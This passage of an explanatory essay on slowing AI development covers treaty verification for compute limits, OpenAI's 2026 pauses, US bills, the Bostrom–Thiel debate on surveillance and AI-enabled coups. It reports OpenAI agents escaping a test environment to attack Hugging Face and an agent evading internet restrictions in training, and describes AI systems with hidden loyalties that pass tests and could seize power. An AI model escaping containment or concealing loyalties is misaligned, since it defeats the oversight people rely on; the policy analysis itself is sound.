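The third premise is more technical than the others, and supporters of restraint have done most of their work on it. Checking compliance with a treaty like MIRI's would involve four tasks.

Governments would first have to locate the chips. They could use sales records, satellite images, electricity use, interviews with people who build data centres and, if necessary, the police. A site with 100,000 H100s is very hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and say that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Their limit of 16 is therefore well below the size they are confident of finding. New chips are easier to track than old ones because only two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips need, and inspectors could start counting there. Inspecting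 chip factories in Taiwan would be diplomatically awkward because China does not recognise it as a state. But Taiwan already lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States, and a similar arrangement could cover the factories.

Inspectors would then visit the declared data centres and check what they found against a register of chips, which each country would update every 90 days. They could also install cameras and seals. Little of this would have to be invented, since the IAEA already runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place. If a member suspected a secret site, it could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

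The draft treaty would let the United States and China each refuse a challenge inspection of its own sites, which is a serious flaw in a treaty meant for two countries that don't trust each other. A challenge inspection needs the agreement of the treaty's Executive Council, which would at first consist of those two countries and decide by consensus. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, is stricter on paper, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. The draft does let the two countries keep spying on each other, and a refusal would look suspicious.

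The hardest task is finding out what a chip has been used for. The operator would declare every large job, and inspectors would check whether the power consumption, heat and network traffic matched the declaration. They could also rerun some of the declared jobs and compare the results. A cruder method is to connect the chips with slow cables. With 2025 methods, chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to run a finished one, so a data centre with slow cables could serve a chatbot but not train a large new one. The distinction between training and use is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error, and much of the computing goes into running the model to produce the attempts. From outside, that can look like ordinary use.

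Researchers would like to build the checks into the chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) collect several proposals for a "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Chips could be designed to stop at a set amount of computing, to work only if their owner regularly renews a licence, or to connect at high speed only to a fixed group of other chips. They concede that the methods that alter hardware are not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for a version that could withstand a capable government, with weaker versions possible in months. Until then, the fallback is to switch off any chips that inspectors can't check and make sure they stay off.

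Finally, the treaty relies on people to reveal violations. Members would protect whistleblowers and their families, offer them asylum, keep anonymous reporting channels open and treat secrecy clauses in employment contracts as void. Inspectors would also interview researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred really matter, so it is feasible to know what most of them are doing. That argument has weakened since 2025, because a secret project that can use AI agents for much of its research needs fewer people who might talk.

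| Job | Available now | Still research |
|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Sales records, satellites, power use, police powers | Reliable ways to find very small clusters |
| Inspecting data centres | Inspectors, cameras, seals, serial numbers | Remote monitoring that an owner can't bypass |
| Checking use | Power and traffic readings, slow cables, switching chips off | Secure checks inside the chip; spotting dangerous uses of a finished model |
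| Hearing from insiders | Interviews, anonymous channels, asylum | No new technology needed, but many countries would need new laws |

*Cold War to Code War* (2024), by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, cites the arms talks of the 1970s as an encouraging precedent. The superpowers checked each other's missiles mostly from a distance and gained some trust by doing so. But satellites can count missile silos and can't show what a data centre is computing, so for AI, intrusive inspections would have to come at the start, when trust is lowest.

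### Cheating with fewer chips

Rivals would certainly be tempted to cheat, and they could, because the treaty lets existing chips keep running. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could expel the inspectors and start training quickly. If members destroyed their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the chips' benefits. Scher and colleagues bet instead on early detection and a credible threat of force.

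Hidden cheating is harder to deal with than open defiance, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given level of ability requires. The treaty proposal uses an estimate that the requirement falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations to train when the treaty begins would need little more than 10²² after four years. Sixteen H100s, which the treaty would allow anybody to own without inspection, could then train it in about nine days. A single invention can also speed up the decline. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

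This calculation is the reason for the ban on research, since a treaty that limited only chips would be close to useless within about five years. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a milder remedy, in which an expert panel would regularly lower the threshold as models reached the same test scores with less compute. That would keep the rule up to date, but it would eventually bring ordinary computers under inspection, which Scher and colleagues say would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

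Nobody has much experience of enforcing a ban on ideas. Scher and colleagues expect a ban to slow the field a great deal because most researchers would obey the law and want a salary, and they are probably right. They also admit that a few people working on a different approach to AI, with ordinary hardware, might go unnoticed. The third premise therefore holds fairly well for big training runs, which inspectors could start to check with present methods, but poorly for research. How much that matters depends on whether superintelligence will need big training runs, which nobody knows.

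### What would the delay buy?

Scher and colleagues want time for research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a several-year record of solving the problems they set themselves, and once governments had dealt with misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power. A critic could fairly say that governments have never finished dealing with any of those last three, so a pause on these terms might never end.

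OpenAI would use the time differently. Lehane writes that the company aims to build automated researchers that work under human supervision and make each generation of AI safer than the last. On that view, a long halt would take away the best tool for solving the problem. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may not be trustworthy or capable enough to do this work, and that a system able to do it well would already be dangerous to build. This is the most important disagreement for the fourth premise, and there is little evidence to settle it because the systems don't exist yet.

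A few months' delay could also give defenders more time to secure computer systems, whatever turns out to be true about alignment. It could lengthen what Greg Brockman of OpenAI has called a "defenders window", a limited period when defenders can use the best AI to repair those systems before attackers get anything as good.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI gave the clearest example of restraint in 2026, and did so largely because its own models had misbehaved. In July a swarm of its agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI also had early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the top level of cybersecurity risk in its own rules. OpenAI cited both developments in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August.

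OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety work. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading laboratory publicly slowed a model over its hacking ability. But the delay was brief. Fortune (2026) reported that by early September OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical".

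On 9 September Lehane wrote that OpenAI had strengthened the isolation of its research systems. Eleven days later the company paused again, this time halting training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. During a training run, an agent had got round OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon writes that the halt came just hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites. But OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September, several days before that disclosure, so the escape during training seems to be the more direct cause.

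The second pause ended on 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, uses its strongest models to look for holes in the containment, and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These are real improvements, and OpenAI made them in weeks, which is some evidence that even a short delay helps. But the company had to stop twice in three months, which suggests that the first delay achieved little.

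Rivals probably did not slow down in response. Dario Amodei announced a slowdown at Anthropic in September, but Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models within a week of calling for a slower pace. No Chinese company is known to have followed. OpenAI was repairing its own safeguards and did not make its pauses conditional on anyone else's. A competitor could reasonably have seen the pauses as a chance to catch up.

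The pauses also bound only OpenAI, which decided when to stop, when to restart and what counted as safe enough. Lehane says this is not good enough. OpenAI wants Congress to pass compulsory safety rules and countries to agree on "when and how development should slow or stop". The company has a selfish reason to want such rules, because its competitors would carry the same burdens, but the rules may still be good.

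### Bills in Congress

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which comes closer than any other American bill to the October 2025 statement. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The list of traits is meant to solve the problem that the statement left open, because it forbids steps toward superintelligence as well as superintelligence itself. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes the main objection, which is that the bill would outlaw AI that already exists. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI.

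The SAFE AI Act would control the speed of development without banning a particular kind of system. It would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to other people. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the bill as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It compares the draft with two other proposals that would also let the government block dangerous models: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company released an advanced model.

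None of these proposals is law. Their chances improved in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress, but Trump would still have to sign a bill or Congress would have to override his veto. The SAFE AI Act's power to limit growth would also come late, because most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. An American limit would not apply to laboratories in China, which MIRI estimates could catch up in about six months if American development stopped. A president could offer such a law as half of a bargain with Beijing. It would be more convincing than a promise, because the Chinese government could see that American companies had to obey it.

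## Would preventing a race concentrate the power that people fear?

To stop every dangerous AI project, somebody would have to find each one and overrule the people running it. An authority with that power over laboratories and armies could probably use it against newspapers and opposition parties too, and a later leader might do so. But if nobody has that power, governments and companies may keep racing until one of them causes a disaster or wins and dominates everybody else. The obvious protection against either catastrophe or tyranny therefore seems to make the other more likely.

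The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known argument that the world may need such an authority. The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded the data-analytics company Palantir, has replied that a world tyranny would come to power through fear of catastrophe.

### Bostrom's urn

Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

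In Bostrom's main example, Leo Szilard discovers that anybody can cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard could not persuade other physicists to keep the discovery secret without telling them what it was. A government could close the physics departments, but some of the students forced out would work out why. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed. Bostrom thinks it was luck that real nuclear bombs turned out to be much harder to make.

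Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

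A black ball could do its damage in several ways, and they call for different protection.

| How the danger arises | Bostrom's example | What might contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops nearly every attempt |
| A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something disastrous | A nuclear stand-off in which it is safe to strike first | Global governance |
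| Very many people each do a little damage | Global warming several times worse than the real thing | Global governance that makes every state regulate |
| A technology has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that accidentally destroys the planet | More caution, if everybody shows it |

Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence in the second row because whoever is ahead may launch an unsafe AI rather than lose. An AI model that helped anyone make a deadly pathogen would belong in the first row.

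### Why Bostrom ends up with surveillance

If individuals could destroy cities, a government could not rely on threats of punishment. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty. In a world of 8 billion people, that would be more than 8,000.

Changing some of their minds would help less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a disaster would take one person with a virus or thousands with bombs. Suppose the number needed is between 1 and 10,000, and is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on). With 8,000 such people in the world, the chance of disaster is about 98%, and halving their number to 4,000 lowers it only to about 90%.

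So a government would have to catch people while they were preparing. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that hangs around the neck. AI screens the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a human officer in a "patriot monitoring station", who can question the wearer or send the police. The station's name suggests that Bostrom knew the system would sound oppressive. At $140 per person per year, watching everybody would cost less than 1% of world output.

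Surveillance at home would not stop a government from launching a war or racing to build a dangerous AI, and might even strengthen a government that wanted to. A state could also refuse to watch its own citizens, and one refusal might be enough to allow a catastrophe if a single person could start a pandemic. Bostrom therefore adds global governance strong enough to overrule states on such matters. As far as this argument goes, he says, one superpower could provide it if it were dominant enough to impose safety on everyone else, so it need not be democratic or even international.

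Waiting until the danger appears to build a surveillance system might not work, because the system would take years to build and a blogger could explain in an afternoon a new way of killing millions of people. Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, but admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government would only have to switch the system on.

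In 2019 the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell reported, in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, that Bostrom had argued for mass surveillance. His paper is more guarded. In it he offers one reason for surveillance and global governance, which is stronger the more likely his hypothesis is to be true, but he does not judge whether the reasons against them are stronger. Bostrom concedes that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a bad ideology or a special interest captured it, people might never get the chance to show that another system worked better.

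Bostrom also suggests a safeguard called structured transparency. Several independent parties would have to agree before the surveillance system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. He sees no fundamental technical barrier to this, but doesn't say how likely anyone is to achieve it.

The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, admires Bostrom but observes that he has spent years pointing out future problems that more governance could help with. This is a useful warning against looking only for that kind of problem. Somebody who looked as hard for ways that governance could destroy civilisation would find plenty, and several twentieth-century governments killed millions of their own citizens. Bostrom counts ideologies and institutional designs as technologies, so by his definitions a world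 surveillance state could itself be a black ball.

His argument also supports much less surveillance of AI than of home-made bombs, at least for now. A government that wanted to slow the race would need to monitor only the few very large data centres where developers train frontier models, not the whole population. The case for monitoring individuals grows only as downloadable models become more dangerous.

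### Thiel's reply

Thiel answered Bostrom in an interview recorded in October 2024 by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. He used the language of Christian prophecy, in which the Antichrist is a false saviour who comes to rule the world. Two novels from the early twentieth century, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, describe such a ruler, but Thiel thinks neither explains how one man could take over. He thinks nuclear weapons have since provided the explanation. The Antichrist would succeed "by talking about Armageddon all the time", frightening people enough to accept any power that promised peace and safety.

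Thiel's argument doesn't depend on religion. He says frightening technologies make people want an authority that can stop everyone, everywhere. That authority would have to monitor every keystroke to stop anybody from programming a dangerous AI. Nothing could check it, because there would be "no outside left", and people could no longer escape to a freer country or one with lower taxes. Thiel compares this to an East Germany that nobody could leave. He also doubts that a world government could safely leave most decisions to local bodies, as some of its supporters hope, because control of nuclear weapons or the climate would have to be central.

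Thiel accepts that the technologies are dangerous. He says people should worry about both Armageddon and the one-world state, but more about the state because nobody else does. He also thinks stopping technology would be worse than continuing, because people in a society without growth would fight over what already existed and turn to authoritarian rulers. In a 2025 interview quoted by The New World, he called one-world governance "the default political solution" people have for existential risks.

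He has since sharpened the argument. In July 2026 the religious magazine *First Things* published his essay "The Pope and the Antichrist", according to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that Thiel and his co-author, Sam Wolfe, portray the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who builds harmonised regulation. In Thiel's scheme AI safety researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky are "legionnaires", who help to build the Antichrist's institutions without knowing it. Thiel has also reportedly suggested that Pope Leo XIV, who wrote an encyclical on AI, could be a tool of the Antichrist, as Ventureyra (2026) notes in *Why Is Peter Thiel so Preoccupied With the Antichrist?*

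Lichtenberg objects that this shuts down debate, because nobody can discuss the details of a regulation in good faith with a servant of the Antichrist. He adds that Thiel's villain closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. That resemblance proves little, since people with something to gain are sometimes right, although it is awkward that Thiel, who fears a surveillance state, co-founded a company that sells surveillance software to governments. The first objection is more serious, because a test for dangerous models would create far less power than a world government, and Thiel's later version makes that difference hard to discuss.

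### The best answer to each

The history of nuclear weapons is evidence against Thiel's mechanism. Robinson, the interviewer, played him part of the 1946 film *One World or None*, made when fear of the bomb was fresh and the American government was proposing international control. Neither of the film's alternatives happened. Frightened people mostly gave more power to their own governments, which built more bombs. Fear concentrated power in Washington and Moscow, and with AI it is more likely to strengthen national governments again than to hand control to the UN. It is also no longer true that nobody worries about a world state, since opposition to global governance of AI is now official American policy.

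Thiel's argument also leaves out another way a one-world state could arise. If superintelligence would give its first owner a lasting military advantage, the winner of an unrestrained race could rule everyone without a treaty or any appeal to fear of catastrophe. Someone who shares Thiel's fear and believes superintelligence would give that advantage has a strong reason to want limits on the race.

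In his best reply to Thiel, Bostrom suggests that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by making a worse project less likely in a crisis. He thinks that after losing a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If so, such a disaster would give a would-be tyrant the best opening, and people who fear tyranny should be keen to prevent the disaster.

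Thiel's best reply to Bostrom is that a world authority's mistakes would be harder to correct because it would make them everywhere at once. When one country adopts a disastrous policy, people elsewhere can see the result, refuse to copy it and take in refugees. Bostrom agrees that this is a danger, but his framework gives no way to compare it with the danger of having no authority. The harm from a world authority may also be permanent, while some of the disasters he counts as devastation would leave survivors who could recover.

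The two men are closer than their language suggests. Thiel says that asking "Antichrist or Armageddon?" is useful because both options sound bad, which pushes people to look for a third. On trade, he suggests that countries should still make treaties but have them negotiated by somebody who doesn't believe in free trade, because a sceptic will read the details and hold out for better terms. The same advice would suit an AI treaty, since a negotiator who dreaded world government would insist on a short list of powers, an expiry date and the right to leave. By that reasoning, Kratsios, who has led Washington's opposition to global governance of AI, would be well suited to negotiate one.

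### Taking power with very few helpers

Bostrom and Thiel both assume that the danger of tyranny comes from a powerful authority. But a much smaller group might be able to seize power if it controlled advanced AI. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought.

People who want to take over a country have always needed many others to help, including soldiers who obey, officials who keep working and police who make arrests. Bostrom mentions in a note that the leaders of the Soviet coup of August 1991 at one point held all three of the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear launch. The coup still collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not attack the crowd around the Russian parliament, and its leaders could not govern with nuclear weapons alone.

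AI might be able to do the work of the people who refused. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

- A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Nobody would be left to disobey an illegal order.
- The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty. The systems would pass their tests, the army would buy them, and they would later take orders from their maker.
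- A few people inside a company or government could keep the best AI for themselves, and use its skill in hacking, planning, persuasion and weapons design to gain power until they could take over.

This is a forecast, and nobody has staged such a coup. It would require AI that can run much of an army or a ministry without human help, and robots or weapons to act in the physical world. A leader would also have to trust the AI with enough power to carry out the coup, and the AI could use that power to keep the country for itself. But leaders have taken reckless risks to gain or keep office before, and the second and third routes could begin inside a laboratory before the public knew that the necessary AI existed.

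### One central project or several rivals?

Each extra AI project gives another group of leaders the chance to try to seize power. But rivals with similarly capable AI can help defend the government and check each other's systems for hidden loyalties.

Having more AI projects means more groups that might attempt a coup, but also more rivals that could stop one. To compare these effects with invented numbers, suppose the leaders of any one project have a 2% chance of attempting a coup. If there is only one project, nobody else has AI that could stop them, so suppose an attempt has an 80% chance of success. The overall risk is then 1.6%. With five projects, the chance that at least one group tries rises to nearly 10%. If rivals reduce the success rate to 10%, the overall risk falls to about 1%, but if they reduce it only to 40%, the risk is about 4%. Five projects are safer than one if competition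 makes each attempt less than roughly a fifth as likely to succeed.

Rival AI projects could well protect a country from a project used to seize power if they are all close in capability, but not if that project is far ahead, because the rivals would then be defending the country with much weaker AI. The rivals also have to be independent of whoever might seize power. Five American companies offer little protection against an American president who can order all five to cooperate, and a Chinese laboratory offers American voters almost none.

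The argument therefore seems to count more against one central project, especially one that a head of government controls. Supporters of centralisation can answer that a single project is easier to guard and under less pressure to hurry, so its auditors would have more time to look for secret loyalties. Longer audits would help against a rogue engineer, but much less against the leader who appoints the auditors. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their best systems with several outside bodies, and that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. Both measures are easier with several projects, though a central project could adopt the first if forced to.

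Several rivals may also race each other, which makes accidents more likely. Somebody could accept everything in *AI-Enabled Coups* and still prefer a single project because they think an accident is more likely than a coup. The best arrangement would keep several independent projects but stop them from hurrying, which is roughly what designers of AI agreements are trying to achieve.

### Who could abuse each arrangement?

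The main proposals put the power to build or block advanced AI in quite different hands.

| Arrangement | Who could abuse it | Check on abuse | How the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One international laboratory | Its managers, or the country that hosts it | Several governments must approve important decisions | The host seizes the laboratory, or one faction captures the board |
| One national project | The head of government, or the project's leaders | Courts, legislators and staff who refuse orders | Secrecy keeps out the courts, and AI replaces the staff |
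| A club of leading states | The members, at the expense of everybody else | Members watch one another and owe benefits to outsiders | Members agree among themselves and withhold the benefits |
| Mutual inspection with no central owner | Each government, at home | Each side can expose the other's cheating and leave | One side blocks inspectors, or both ignore abuses at home |
| Wide release of open-weight models | Anyone with the model, and above all those with the most chips | Nobody can cut off other users | Nobody can withdraw a dangerous model |

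The plan for a single international laboratory comes closest to what the consultants of 1946 wanted for atomic energy. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived that idea for emerging technologies, while admitting that it would reduce national sovereignty. Spreading the sites among many countries, as the consultants planned for nuclear plants, would work badly for AI, because a government that seized one site could copy the whole finished model. The laboratory could give each member a copy to preserve the balance of power, but spies would then have more places to steal it from.

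The laboratory could also borrow Bostrom's structured transparency and require several governments to unlock the model together. That would limit the managers' power, but it would also give each government a veto, the kind Baruch wanted to rule out in 1946.

A single national project would be subject to the most familiar checks on power. These checks have worked against presidents before, but they depend on people finding out what the project is doing and being able to refuse. Classification makes it difficult to find out, and AI that does the staff's work would remove much of the ability to refuse. Other countries would also have good reason to start their own projects, so a national project might concentrate power within one country without ending the international race.

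Two of the club proposals that Hatz reviews borrow from nuclear agreements. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" takes its name from "Atoms for Peace", Eisenhower's 1953 offer. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly restrict supplies of chips and other essentials to non-members. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest a modified Non-Proliferation Treaty, or "NPT+", under which a limited number of states would have advanced AI, follow rules on its use, and share the benefits. This might need less intrusive inspection than a ban, because some states would be allowed to have the technology.

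The promise of benefits makes a club fairer than a cartel, but Hatz notes the common criticism that it could still divide the world into states that have AI and states that depend on them. The dependence could be worse than it was with nuclear power, because a country can keep running a reactor for a while after a quarrel with its supplier, but a supplier can cut off access to a model within minutes. A club could reduce this danger by letting poorer members own some of the chips and keep copies of good models, though each copy would weaken the control the club exists to provide.

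Wide release of open-weight models gives the best protection against an authority deciding who may use AI or what it may say. Outsiders can also study a published model for hidden loyalties, although they may not find them. Open release does less to equalise power than its supporters hope, because a government with a million chips can run far more copies than a village school can. It also depends on developers continuing to publish their best work, which they can stop doing at any time. If a published model ever made mass destruction easy, the world would be in the first row of Bostrom's table, where the only remedy he can find is to watch everybody. Open release could then create overwhelming demand for the central control it was meant to prevent.

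Apart from open release, mutual inspection creates the least new power of the five, and it needs no owner that somebody could take over. But nobody can compel a great power to keep its word. Many of the writers whom Hatz reviews think that no single nuclear institution will suit AI and prefer to combine parts of several, so mutual inspection might be one part of a larger arrangement.

### An agreement that only caps compute

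Suppose that the United States and China agree on only two rules. Neither will allow a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and each will let the other's inspectors visit every site with more than 1,000 H100 chips or their equivalent. They do not create a joint laboratory or a world agency, and they do not ban research. Either country can leave after six months' notice. The numbers are invented to illustrate how such an agreement would work.

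At the speed assumed in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would take about three years to reach the cap, giving spies or whistleblowers plenty of time to find it. A declared site with 100,000 H100s could reach the cap in less than two weeks, so inspectors would have to stay or leave instruments behind rather than visit occasionally.

Suppose American inspectors find a Chinese data centre using more electricity than its declared work should need. They can ask for an explanation, and ask the operator to repeat part of the work while they watch. If China refuses, they can report this to the US government, which can complain publicly, threaten to leave the agreement and eventually resume its own large training runs. The inspectors can't arrest anybody, switch off the chips or take the model away. Chinese inspectors in Texas would have the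 same rights and limits.

| Power | Does the agreement create it? | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| To count chips and enter large data centres | Yes | The other country's inspectors |
| To make companies report large training runs and stop those above the cap | Yes, where a government lacks it | Each government, over its own companies |
| To change the cap | Yes | The two governments, only by agreement |
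| To own or run a shared frontier model | No | Nobody |
| To decide what chatbots may say | No | Nobody new |
| To monitor what individuals do with AI | No | Nobody new |
| To punish a violator by force | No | Nobody new |

The agreement would give the most new power to national governments. It would create nothing like a world state, and on the day it was signed there would be little reason to call it a step toward one. To keep its promise, the US government would need a law that let officials find every large cluster in the country and stop what it was running. The Chinese government already has most of that authority. Americans who fear their own government therefore have more reason to worry about that law than about the inspectors, especially if it lets officials stop any run they dislike and not only those above the cap.

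The agreement would also do almost nothing to prevent an AI-enabled coup. A leader could use models below the cap, or models built before it took effect. Chinese inspectors might notice a secret American government project, but they would report it to their own government, so Chinese officials could learn about it before American voters did. Publishing the inspection reports, with commercial secrets removed, would help voters learn about such projects.

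A company could also move its training to a state that had not signed the agreement. Washington and Beijing would then be tempted to stop selling chips to that state until it joined. If they did, small countries could reasonably complain that two great powers were deciding how much AI they could build.

Better algorithms would also make the cap less effective over time, as they would the limits in the institute's draft treaty. At the rate of improvement assumed there, the two governments would have to cut the cap to about 4 × 10²⁴ operations after three years to keep the same abilities out of reach. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could then exceed it in about six weeks. To restore the original three-year margin, inspectors would have to cover every site with more than about 37 chips, and many universities and hospitals have that many. The governments could let the cap go out of date, and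 the race would resume, or keep lowering it and inspect more and more places like these. With an expiry date, they would at least have to defend that choice in public every few years.
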